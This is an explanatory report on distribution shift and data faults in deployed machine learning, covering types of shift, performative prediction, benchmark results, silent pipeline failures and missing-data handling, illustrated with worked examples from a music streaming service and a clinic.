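# Distribution Shift and Data Faults in Deployed Machine Learning

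## What a deployed model assumes about its data

Machine learning is a way of building software in which an algorithm fits a rule, called a model, to recorded examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Banks use models to score loan applications, shops use them to rank products, and subscription companies use them to predict which customers are about to leave. A model is reliable only on data that resemble the examples it was fitted to, which are called its training data. The distribution of a set of data is a full description of which values occur, how often, and in what combinations. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it receives in operation.

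Such a difference can arise because people, objects or behaviour in the world have changed. It can also arise because the pipeline, the software that gathers, stores and prepares the data, has lost, delayed or altered some of it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, distinguishes the model from the machine learning system around it. The model is a function with parameters learned from data. The surrounding system consists of data sources, transformations, serving software, the application that uses the predictions, and the people who act on them. The model is often a small fraction of the whole, and much of the operational risk lies outside it.

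### Training, testing and serving

*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to practice at Google, defines the basic terms. An instance is the thing one wants a prediction about, such as a customer whose subscription runs out next week. A feature is a property of the instance, such as songs played in the past month or method of payment. The label is the answer, here whether the customer renewed. An example is an instance with its features and its label.

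A training algorithm adjusts the parameters of a function f until its average loss on n examples, (1/n) Σ l(f(x_i), y_i), is small, where l measures how bad the prediction f(x_i) is given the label y_i. Engineers want a small expected loss over every case the model could meet, but they cannot compute it because they never have the whole population. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, presents the average as a practical substitute for the expectation. The substitution makes sense only if the examples come from the same distribution as the future cases.

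A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers hold some examples back as a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that the field depends on. It works because the model is fixed before it is evaluated on the test set. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that measuring the test error is therefore just estimating a mean, while the training error is biased because the model depends on the training examples. By the usual large-sample approximation, about 10,000 test examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. 1cademy's *Sample Complexity for Error Estimation* gives about 15,000 using Hoeffding's inequality, which is more conservative but does not rely on the approximation.

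That margin covers only the chance variation in sampling from one population. A test set is usually a random slice of the same collection as the training set, so both share any peculiarity of that collection. The textbook describes a startup, advised by some of its authors, that was developing a blood test for a disease mainly of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to obtain, so the company took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, in both training and testing, because students differ from elderly patients in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. Among real patients, most of those differences would have disappeared, and so would most of the classifier's accuracy.

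Less extreme cases arise because a test score is an average weighted by the mix of inputs in the test set. Suppose a vehicle detector is right on 95% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones. It scores 94.3% on a test set with 2% fog, but the unchanged detector scores 77.5% where half the images show fog.

Any promise about a deployed model's accuracy depends on an assumption about how the new data relate to the old, and no algorithm removes that dependence entirely. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a deliberately contrived example in which the pictures stay the same but the correct labels for cats and dogs are swapped. Without new labels, nobody could tell that this had happened.

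Serving is the stage when the model makes predictions for real use, either in batches (every customer, once a night) or one at a time as requests arrive. Labels come late at this stage. A company learns that a customer has left only after a period without renewal, and a lender may wait months to learn of a default. Operators therefore compare current data with reference data, which is labelled data from a period when the model was known to perform acceptably, such as the original test set or data from a good month. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) write R for the reference batch and E for the batch under evaluation, which is usually a recent day or week of unlabelled data.

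### One prediction, from event to decision

The running example is a music streaming service. Its model scores subscriptions that expire in seven days and predicts which users will fail to renew within 30 days of expiry. Each prediction depends on a long series of earlier steps.

When a user plays a song, the app logs her identifier, the track and the time. A storage system collects the logs in a source table. A scheduled job joins that table to others by matching rows with the same identifier, which puts a user's plays alongside her age, country and payment method. The job computes features from the joined rows, such as the number of plays in the past 30 days, and writes them to a feature table. At prediction time, the serving software reads her row, arranges it as a list of numbers called the feature vector, and passes it to the model. The model returns a score, such as 0.7. A decision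 rule compares the score with a threshold and sends her a discount.

The stages are much the same elsewhere. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce, and traced incidents through similar stages. Different teams often own different stages. Decision rules accumulate at the last stage, and one participant guessed that his organisation had a hundred times as many rules as models. Participants in six of the seven sessions reported data integrity problems, such as tables that had stopped updating or held wrong values, and these were the dominant kind of failure across the sessions. The sample is small and consists of people who chose to talk about monitoring, so it cannot establish an industry-wide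 failure rate, but it does show that practitioners in quite different businesses encounter problems before the data reach the model.

### The true value and the recorded value

The feature vector does not record how its values were produced. A zero in the field for plays may mean that the user played nothing or that the job found no events under her identifier. To separate these cases, Leest and colleagues borrow the distinction between true and measured values from the statistics of measurement and apply it to the whole pipeline.

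X stands for the features as they are in the world and Y for the true outcome. X* stands for the features as the pipeline records them, and X* is all that the model receives: its prediction is f(X*), never f(X). Two things then determine what arrives. P(X,Y) is the joint distribution of true features and outcomes in the population. P(X*|X) describes the pipeline: given the true features, how probable is each possible record of them? The distribution of recorded features combines the two,

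P(X*) = Σ P(X*|X = x) P(X = x), summed over all true values x,

and a change in either factor can move the left-hand side in the same way.

A population change is a shift that originates in P(X,Y), and a data fault is one that originates in P(X*|X). At the music service, recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them really are about to cancel. It may also fall because a failed table join has filled the field with zeros, while people listen and renew as before. The chart of recorded listening can look identical in both cases, but the operator may need to retrain or recalibrate the model after a population change, whereas someone must repair a failed join.

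A model can work with inaccurate data if the pipeline is consistent between training and operation. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high doesn't cause a shift if it had the same error when the training data were collected, because the model was fitted to the biased readings. Recalibrating the thermometer after training does cause one. Training-serving skew, in which the software computes or delivers a feature differently in operation than in training, is also an inconsistency between two versions, each of which may be defensible by itself.

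Labels also pass through a pipeline, so the recorded outcome Y* can differ from the true outcome Y. Such an error distorts the measured accuracy of a model already in service but does not change its predictions.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, reports the same distinction as one between "natural" drift, which comes from changes in users or markets, and "unnatural" drift, which comes from mismatched data formats and pipeline errors. It also notes that a violated data rule may be a sign of poisoning, in which an attacker plants false records. This report covers only accidental problems and leaves deliberate tampering to computer security, because an attacker, unlike a failed join, can study the checks and choose changes that pass them.

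### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Statisticians classify population changes by which part of P(X,Y) has moved. The most general definition, which *Shift Happens* (2021) uses, counts any change in the joint distribution. The finer classification rests on the two ways of factoring it:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

With subscripts R for the reference data and E for the current data, the standard cases are these:

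- Covariate shift: P_R(X) ≠ P_E(X), while P_R(Y|X) = P_E(Y|X). The inputs change and their relation to the outcome does not.
- Label shift: P_R(Y) ≠ P_E(Y), while P_R(X|Y) = P_E(X|Y). Outcomes become more or less frequent, but each outcome still goes with the same kinds of input.
- Concept drift: P_R(Y|X) ≠ P_E(Y|X). The same input now calls for a different answer.

The fog example above is covariate shift. A truck in fog is still a truck, but the detector fails because its training set contained few foggy images. *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation for the dataset-testing library DataEval, uses the same example. It illustrates concept drift with a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs in another. Label shift is the natural assumption when the outcome causes the features. For example, diseases cause symptoms, so when a disease becomes more common, its symptoms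 appear more often, but patients who have it show much the same symptoms as before.

Label shift can make a model's probabilities wrong. Suppose half the training images contained a target, and the model gives a new image a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one image in twenty contains a target in operation, Bayes' theorem reduces those odds to 4 × (1/19), or about 0.21, which is a probability of 0.17. An operator who acts on every score above 0.5 will therefore raise many false alarms. If the new frequency is known, the same calculation corrects the scores, and *Shift Happens* describes it as a standard adjustment.

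The calculation also shows that the categories overlap, since the change in P(Y) has changed P(Y|X) as well. In practice, people call this label shift when the change in P(Y) explains the whole change in P(Y|X), and concept drift when the relation between X and Y has itself changed. DataEval uses "concept drift" only when P(X) stays the same, a condition many writers omit. According to its documentation, real events often involve all three kinds of shift at once.

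An operator cannot always tell from the data which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift (also called prior probability shift or target shift) from covariate shift. When the current batch has no labels, the operator sees only the inputs, and a surge of coughing patients could mean either that influenza has increased or that the clinic has begun to admit more people with coughs. The operator needs knowledge of the clinic to decide between these explanations.

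A data fault can be mistaken for concept drift, because the definitions concern the true inputs X and an operator has only the recorded inputs X*. After the failed join, many users with zero recorded plays are in fact active and will renew, so the share of users with a recorded zero who cancel is lower than in the reference data. P(Y|X*) has therefore changed, although P(Y|X), the relation between real listening and real cancellation, has not.

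### Failure without an error

When ordinary software reaches an operation it cannot perform, it often stops, logs an error and alerts an engineer. A model, however, does arithmetic on a list of numbers and produces a score for any list of the right length and type. It can therefore fail silently, which means that it keeps producing plausible outputs and raises no error. Naveed and colleagues point out that such a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse, so the measures that engineers watch for other software, such as response time and error rate, may look normal.

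Silent failures can last for months. In the 2025 focus groups, one practitioner told Leest and colleagues about a filter that had excluded a quarter of the team's data for a few months before anyone noticed. Another described technically valid changes to the configuration of decision rules, after which the system ran normally but took the wrong action. Zinkevich reports that Google's app store, Play, once relied on a table that had not been updated for six months, and that refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. These are engineers' recollections rather than controlled measurements, but the Play case gives some idea of how much performance can be lost while a system runs well enough that nobody has a reason to check it.

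When a model gives no error message, somebody has to notice that its outputs are wrong. In five of the seven focus groups, teams relied at least partly on the informal judgment of analysts and product staff. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." Nobody had written down the staff's expectations as checks.

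## How operating conditions change after training

A population change can raise a model's error even when the pipeline works as it did in training. These changes differ in how much harm they do and in which measurements would reveal them.

### From changed conditions to wrong predictions

Suppose that the music service has two groups of subscribers. Group A has subscribed for years and has long listening histories, and the model is wrong about 5% of them. Group B joined recently and has little history, and the model is wrong about 20% of them. As in the fog example, the total is an average weighted by the mix, here with error rates e and shares w:

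total error = w_A e_A + w_B e_B.

A model that predicts whether subscribers will renew or cancel has an error rate of 5% in group A and 20% in group B. With 90% of subscribers in group A, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. New users from an advertising campaign then change the mix to 60/40, and the overall rate rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. If the error rate within each group has stayed the same, an operator with labelled reference data for both groups can forecast the 11% from the new mix, without waiting for anyone to renew or cancel.

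A change in prevalence, which is how common the outcome is, does a different kind of damage. Take a clinic whose model screens patients for an infection. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of infected patients, and its specificity is 90%, meaning that it correctly passes over 90% of the others. Under label shift both rates stay the same when the infection becomes rarer. For every 1,000 patients, the results are these:

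| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Uninfected patients | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | about 16% |

With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence π, the share of alarms that are correct is sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)). The model classifies 90% of patients correctly in both columns, so a chart of its accuracy would stay flat even as doctors found that five in six alarms were false. Missed infections fall from 10 to 2 per 1,000 patients over the same period. Whether the clinic is worse off depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed infection.

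Concept drift can raise the music service's error even when the mix stays at the original 90/10. In this example, a rival launches a cheaper plan, and some long-standing subscribers who would once have stayed now leave, although they listen as much as before. The error on group A rises to 15%, and the total reaches 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 20% = 15.5%. Ages, play counts and payment methods have the same distribution as before, and so do the model's scores, because the model computes them from those inputs. No monitor of inputs or scores can detect the change, so the operator has to wait for the outcomes, which arrive up to 37 days after the prediction. Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, gives the similar example of a three-bedroom apartment in San Francisco that might have cost $2 million before COVID-19 and $1.5 million once many people had left the city, although its size,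 location and other features were the same.

When changes coincide, their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The campaign alone adds 4.5 points to the music service's error, and the rival alone adds 9. Together they raise it to 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 20% = 17%, an increase of only 10.5 points, because the rival affects group A and the campaign has made group A a smaller share of the total. An engineer who wants to divide a loss among its causes has to choose an order in which to count them.

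### Why the size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm

Let e(x) be the model's error rate on inputs with the value x. Under covariate shift e(x) stays the same, and the change in total error is

Σ [P_E(x) − P_R(x)] e(x), summed over all x.

If the model is equally accurate on all inputs, this sum is zero however far the inputs move. Moving half of all traffic from inputs with 5% error to inputs with 6% error adds half a percentage point to the overall error rate, while moving 3% of traffic from inputs with 5% error to inputs with 95% error adds 2.7 points, even though a chart of the inputs would hardly change. Measures of the distance between two input distributions depend on the term in brackets but not on e(x). They still put an upper limit on the rise in error, which cannot exceed the share of traffic that has moved multiplied by the difference between the model's highest and lowest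 error rates.

Concept drift can raise a model's error by making the model out of date or by making the outcome harder to predict, and only the first is a reason to expect much from retraining. Suppose a model predicts "will cancel" for all users with a certain set of features. If their probability of cancelling falls from 0.95 to 0.65, the model's error rate rises from 5% to 35%, but "will cancel" is still the best prediction from those features, so a new model would do no better. If the probability instead falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the error rate rises only from 45% to 55%, but a new model that predicts "will renew" would bring it back to 45%.

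### Sudden, gradual, seasonal and recurring change

Sudden changes follow an event. Huyen's examples include a competitor changing its prices, a launch in a new region and a celebrity mentioning the product. The COVID-19 outbreak probably changed what people wanted when they searched for Wuhan, from travel information in 2019 to information about the place where the disease originated.

Operating conditions can change gradually rather than on a particular date. Huyen retells an executive's story about a model that forecast how much of each item a grocery business would need the following week. The company was pleased with it at first. A year later, the model consistently overestimated demand for some items, which expired on the shelf, and underestimated it for others. Staff corrected the forecasts by hand until the model became too inaccurate to use.

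Seasonal changes follow the calendar. People request more rides in cold weather, air fares rise at holidays, and some companies keep one pricing model for weekdays and another for weekends. Other conditions, such as a price promotion, a rail strike or an outbreak of disease, recur at irregular intervals. Whether conditions recur affects which old data are worth keeping. After a permanent break, earlier examples can mislead a new model, but when conditions recur, examples from the last occurrence become relevant again. Recurrence also affects the choice of reference data, because comparing December with November will show a shift every year, while comparing it with the previous December will show much less.

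A sudden jump on a chart may also come from a data fault. The chief technology officer of a monitoring company told Huyen he estimated that human errors caused 80% of the drifts his service captured. That is one vendor's guess, but it fits the many broken tables that practitioners described in the focus groups.

### Changes that the model causes

The music service sends a discount to a user with a cancellation score of 0.7, and she renews. The records now show a false alarm, although the model may have been right about what she would have done without the discount. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They point out that engineers who ignore this effect see it as an unwelcome distribution shift and respond by retraining.

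To describe the process mathematically, let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of examples Z = (X, Y) that results from deploying it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets out the two basic formulas. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

Risk(θ) = E[l(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Retraining fits each new model to data that the previous one produced:

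θ_(i+1) = the θ that minimises E[l(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_i).

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment generates, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Suppose that 40% of a group of users would cancel a service without a discount. The service gives larger discounts when its model predicts a higher cancellation rate θ for the group, and the actual rate is 0.40 − 0.5θ. The first model, fitted before any discounts, predicts 40%, and the resulting discounts bring the actual rate down to 20%. Engineers retrain the model, which now predicts 20%, so the discounts shrink and the actual rate rises to 30%. The next two rounds give actual rates of 25% and 27.5%, and the process settles at the stable point of 26.7%, where prediction and outcome agree.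 If discounts were twice as effective, so that the actual rate was 0.40 − θ, the predictions would keep alternating between 40% and zero.

The stable and optimal models differ in this example. The average squared error is lowest at a prediction of 32.5%, even though only about 24% of users then cancel. The higher prediction leads to bigger discounts, which make cancellation rarer and therefore easier to predict. A performative model can thus lower its measured error by changing what people do, without describing them more accurately.

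Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point of nearly minimal loss under conditions that broadly require the model's influence on the data to be small, as in the first version of the discount example. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of later work, reports similar results for several models that retrain at the same time and for generative models trained partly on their own output, again provided the effect is weak enough. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that if the data contain a nonzero "stable signal", suitably regularised retraining converges to the direction of that signal, even when the model's influence on the target is arbitrarily large relative to the signal. These theorems concern idealised retraining, and an operator would still have to find out whether such a signal exists in a particular system.

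Some feedback loops reinforce a model's predictions. Huyen describes a song recommender that ranks song A slightly above song B. Users see A first and click on it more, the next model learns from those clicks, and the gap widens. If a hiring model favours applicants with a certain feature, recruiters may interview and hire only those applicants. The company never learns how the others would have performed, so the next training set seems to confirm the first model's preference.

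### Measured losses in new places, groups and years

Researchers have measured the harm from population change mainly with collections of public datasets. *WILDS* (2020) contains ten, most of which test a model on places, people or periods absent from its training data. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, split six tasks by date. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tables, the form of data that banks and subscription companies mostly use, and split them by attributes such as region, school or type of insurance. The losses vary widely:

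| Benchmark | Task and measure | What differs in the test data | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WILDS* | Tumours in tissue images, accuracy | Hospital | 22.9 |
| *WILDS* | Wheat heads in field images, accuracy | Country | 13.7 |
| Yao and colleagues | Death in hospital, AUC | Later years | 18.0 |
| Yao and colleagues | Readmission within 15 days, accuracy | Later years | 11.7 |
| Yao and colleagues | Land use in satellite images, accuracy | Later years | 4.0 |
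| Gardner and colleagues | Pupils' next answers, accuracy | School | 34.5 |
| Gardner and colleagues | Death in intensive care, accuracy | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Gardner and colleagues | Income above a threshold, accuracy | Region | 1.3 |

These figures are not estimates of a typical loss, because all three teams selected datasets on which performance dropped. The WILDS team also tried other shifts, including changes of time period and product category in Amazon reviews, but left many of them out because the drops were modest. The abstract of *Wild-Time* gives an average drop of 20%, but the six results in its main table show an average drop of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores.

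The hospital results come from MIMIC-IV, a large public database of patient records. Yao and colleagues trained models on diagnosis and treatment codes from 2008 to 2013 and tested them on later admissions. They measured predictions of death in hospital by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. Random guessing gives 50%. The AUC fell from 90.9% to 72.9%, but the standard deviation across repeated runs was 9 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, because treatments, patients and record-keeping all change over six years. *WILDS* cites earlier work in which a hospital's switch between electronic record systems was enough to lower performance.

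A fair measurement also needs the right baseline. A wheat detector trained in Europe may do badly in North America because the plants there stand closer together and are harder for any detector to count. The WILDS team therefore trained a second model on images from both regions and tested it on the same North American images. It scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained only on European images, so the shift itself accounts for the difference. A similar check on a dataset of New York police stops had the opposite result. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not help, which suggests that their data were noisier. The tumour result has no such control, because the higher score was measured on data from the training hospitals.

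Gardner and colleagues examined which kind of shift best explained the losses in their tables. The loss rose with the change in the frequency of outcomes, P(Y), with a correlation of about 0.7, and had no clear relation to their measures of covariate shift or concept drift. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only 15 tasks and four of them had by far the largest changes in P(Y).

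*Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers* (2026) presents evidence that larger input shifts can reduce a model's precision. Across nine datasets of changing networks, such as votes in the United Nations, the correlation between precision and the distance from training to test inputs was between −0.81 and −0.93 for three models. The researchers calculated this distance from features that a trained model had extracted, which presumably leaves out many changes that no model would react to. They also compared different datasets, and some of the networks may be harder to predict for reasons other than shift.

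Training methods designed to handle changed conditions have closed few of the gaps between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. WILDS tested three that encourage a model to perform evenly across places or groups, and they generally did no better than ordinary training. The main exception was a detector of abusive comments, whose accuracy on the worst-served demographic group rose from 56% to 70%. In TableShift, the robust methods shrank the gap, but only by lowering accuracy on familiar data. Operators choosing between models should compare accuracy under the new conditions rather than the size of the gap, because a model can have a small gap if its accuracy was poor to begin with.

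### Ageing without a visible break

The benchmarks compare a few large blocks of data, which says little about how quickly a model deteriorates. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated deployment at thousands of different dates. They used 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and four standard kinds of model. In each trial they trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date t₀, waited a random time dT, and divided the later squared error by the one at the start:

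E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀).

A value of 2 means that the mean squared error has doubled. The team excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but still observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

That percentage counts combinations and doesn't measure how severe the degradation was. Many of the datasets are also similar, since 15 cover American airports and 11 cover shares from one stock index. Some models stayed accurate for years even though the data drifted. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for about a year and then deteriorated rapidly, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases, the median error changed little but the spread of errors grew, so monitoring only the median would have missed the problem.

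Errors also rose and fell over the year in airport and hospital data that showed no obvious seasonal pattern. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had more periodic errors, with higher peaks, than one trained on twelve months. A longer training period covers more of the seasons but also includes older examples that may no longer apply.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which data drift can trigger but cannot fully explain. Their results support a narrower claim, that visible drift poorly predicts when a model will fail. A fixed model's expected error depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, so a lasting rise in error requires a change in that distribution. The change may be too small to notice on a chart of the outcome, and one model may be far more sensitive to it than another.

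### Large pretrained models

Most of these measurements are from before 2025 and concern models that engineers trained from scratch or adapted from fairly small general models. Many teams now adapt a large model pretrained on a broad collection of data. This pretraining might protect against change, because conditions that are new to the task may have been common in the pretraining data.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, tested this idea on school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews and the subject categories of scientific papers. They trained each model on all data up to a given period and tested it on every period before and after. On the portraits, they compared 12 networks trained from scratch with nine pretrained image models in which they trained only a simple final layer. Across the three domains, the models that were most accurate on periods in their training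 data lost accuracy fastest, apparently because they relied on detailed features that changed over time. The pretrained models started with lower accuracy but declined more gradually.

The comparison favours pretraining in one respect, because several of the image models learned from web pictures collected after many of the portraits in the "future" test periods were taken. Those periods may therefore not have been entirely new to them. On the text tasks, even the networks without a pretrained encoder of their own used word representations from a pretrained language model, which makes the effect of pretraining less clear.

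In climate modelling, *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports that the most accurate model tested was also the most sensitive to a change in period. The models were trained on the years 1850–2014 and tested on 2015–2023. The temperature error of ClimaX, a large pretrained model, rose by 4.8% in data from one climate simulator and 2.6% in data from another, while the other models' relative errors fell. ClimaX still had the lowest absolute errors, so it remained the best choice for forecast accuracy.

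*Beyond IID* (2026) compares three pretrained models with eight conventional ones on 142 tabular datasets, choosing the test data to suit the application. For example, a bank trying to detect new fraud must test on transactions later than the training data, because a random split would overstate the accuracy of models that exploit information from the future. The pretrained models were competitive on such time-ordered tasks with up to 100,000 training rows. Conventional models did better on larger datasets and on tasks that involved unseen groups, such as a new hospital or country. The research team includes staff of Prior Labs, which develops one of the pretrained models, although the results do not clearly favor that model. The ranking shows which model to prefer under changed conditions, but does not measure how much accuracy any of them lost.

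Pretraining data go out of date as well. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examines three collections of web text used to train language models and finds that their vocabulary, subjects and style shift steadily from year to year. Models trained on text from one period did progressively worse on text from more distant periods. Performance fell more on later text than on earlier text, and a deployed model is always used on text later than its training data.

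## How lost and late data becomes wrong input

Many data faults begin with a missing field, record, table or sensor signal. Models usually can't take a gap as input, so the pipeline fills it with a value, which the model then processes like a measured one.

### From a gap to a number

When the music service's scheduled job looks up a user's plays and finds none, the database returns a null, a marker for "no value". The model needs a number in every position, so the job turns nulls into zeros. This is sensible because a user with no events has normally played nothing. Then the app's developers change the format of user identifiers, and the lookup stops finding events for anyone on the new version. The job replaces those nulls with zeros too, which removes the last trace of the problem, and finishes without an error.

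Statisticians use the word imputation for filling a gap with a substitute value. Zero is one common choice, and others are the training average and the last known value. A zero can make an ordinary user look extreme, an average makes an unusual user look ordinary, and an old value makes a user who has changed look the same as before. The effect on the recorded features X* depends on what went missing:

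| Fault | What the pipeline does | Effect on X* |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Fills one column, such as age, with a default | Affected users all get the same age |
| Failed join | Fills every column that the other table supplied | A whole group of features takes default values together |
| Stale snapshot | Serves the last feature table it managed to compute | Users get their own true values from an earlier date |
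| Lagging event stream | Adds up the events that have arrived so far | Counts of recent activity are too low |
| Truncated file | Reads the part that arrived | Some users get partial counts or zeros |
| Sensor dropout | Passes on an empty, black or repeated frame | The scene looks empty, dark or frozen |

A coding assistant can lose its earlier reasoning in a similar way and still receive a well-formed conversation.

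Stale snapshots are hard to detect. If the table of 30-day play counts is a week old, a user who stopped listening six days ago still looks fully active, but the distribution of play counts over all users may hardly change because last week's users listened about as much as this week's. When Leest and colleagues reproduced such faults on labelled data, snapshots one or two weeks late changed a cancellation model's F1 score by 1.7 points on average. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged users who leave) with recall (the share of leavers the model flags). The AUC changed by only 0.2 points, so the model still ranked users almost as well as before, but the wrong number of them crossed the threshold for being flagged.

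Lag affects some features much more than others. If a taxi service counts trips over the past hour but its event stream runs 20 minutes behind, the count covers only 40 minutes. At a steady rate of trips, it is a third too low. The average duration of those trips may still be nearly right, because missing some trips does not by itself lower an average.

The damage from a truncated file depends on how the file is sorted. If the events are sorted by time, everyone loses the evening's listening. If they are sorted by account number, the newest subscribers get zeros and everyone else's data are correct, which looks like a real change among new subscribers. If the truncated file is the list of expiring subscriptions, the users at the end get no score.

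### A failed join that imitates concept drift

Suppose 1,000 customers have subscriptions that are about to expire. Of these, 200 are inactive, and half of them will leave. The other 800 are active, and 5% of them will leave. In total, 100 + 40 = 140 customers, or 14%, will leave. A simple model flags every customer with zero recorded activity.

A join then fails for a random half of the rows and writes zeros for customer activity. This changes nothing for 100 inactive customers, whose activity was already zero, but it also gives a zero to 400 active customers, of whom 20 will leave.

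| | Join working | Join failed for half |
|---|---|---|
| Customers flagged | 200 | 600 |
| Flagged customers who leave | 100 | 120 |
| Precision | 50% | 20% |
| Recall | 71% | 86% |
| Share of all customers classified correctly | 86% | 50% |
| Share of all customers who leave | 14% | 14% |

Recall has improved because a model that flags three times as many people catches a few more leavers by chance. An operator who tracked only recall would think the model had got better, even though the company sent 480 discounts to customers who were going to stay.

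The customers with a recorded zero are now a mixture, one third inactive and two thirds active. Their rate of leaving is therefore

P(leaves | X* = 0) = 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 5% = 20%,

down from 50%. The rate among customers who are truly inactive, P(leaves | X = 0), is still 50%. To someone who has only the recorded data and the eventual outcomes, this looks like concept drift.

Retraining, the usual remedy for concept drift, makes matters worse here. A model retrained on the faulty data learns that a zero means a 20% risk. When an engineer repairs the join, zeros again mean a 50% risk, and the new model is wrong. Assuming covariate shift is equally misleading. An analyst who saw 600 zeros and applied the old rates would predict 600 × 50% + 400 × 5% = 320 leavers, more than twice the true number.

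### Gaps that carry information

In the example the join failed at random, which made the gaps uninformative about who would leave. Statisticians sort missing data by what the gaps depend on:

- Missing completely at random: the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the data, as with the failed join.
- Missing at random: the chance of a gap depends only on values that the pipeline did record. For example, a join may fail more often in one country, and the country is on file.
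- Missing not at random: the chance of a gap depends on something unrecorded, often the missing value itself. An app that discards oversized logs loses the data of its heaviest listeners.

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives an example from emergency medicine, in which a model predicts brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury are often unable to say what they take, so a missing answer is itself evidence of injury. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 patients have the injury, and that the answer is missing for 60 of them and for 90 of the other 900. Then 60 of the 150 patients without an answer have the injury (40%), compared with 40 of the 850 with an answer (just under 5%).

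A model can use this if it receives a missingness indicator, an extra field M that is 1 when the value is missing and 0 otherwise. Catoire and colleagues distinguish two probabilities that a model might aim at:

P(Y | X_obs) and P(Y | X_obs, M),

where X_obs stands for the values that are present. The second uses more information, so the best possible predictions based on it are at least as accurate. In their simulations, methods that used the pattern of gaps had lower error wherever the gaps were informative.

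A missing-value indicator is not always necessary. Catoire and colleagues cite a proof that a model can reach the same optimum without one if the pipeline fills gaps by almost any fixed rule, including zeros and averages, before training. The model learns what the filled-in value tends to mean, but it has to be flexible enough to treat that value as a special case, which a linear model may not be. Filling gaps with zeros is therefore often harmless if gaps arise in operation for the same reasons and at the same rate as in training.

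Now the hospital connects its system to pharmacy records. The answer is missing only when the connection is down, which happens for a random 150 patients, 10% of whom are injured. The old model still gives them a risk of 40%. It also underestimates the risk for the other 850, because it learned that patients with an answer were mostly well enough to talk. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022) found in simulations that models with an indicator also underestimated the average risk when gaps in the training data depended on the outcome and the data in operation were complete.

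The hospital's data had improved, and nothing there had broken. Catoire and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen when researchers carefully collect complete training data for a model that will later receive incomplete data. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) recommends that developers first establish how gaps will arise in use and how the deployed system will fill them, then treat gaps the same way during training and testing.

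More elaborate imputation doesn't avoid the problem, because a model that estimates missing values learns from the records in which those values are present, and these may differ from the records with gaps. Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, corrected for this difference by importance weighting, which gives more weight to the complete records that are underrepresented. In simulations, the weighting reduced the error in the filled-in values by only 3% on average.

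### The theory of missingness shift

In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) studied what happens when only the pattern of missing data changes. They worked with a healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Public data for the region put the true share between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, and the records could not distinguish "not vaccinated" from "not known". If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would suddenly jump with no change in anyone's health.

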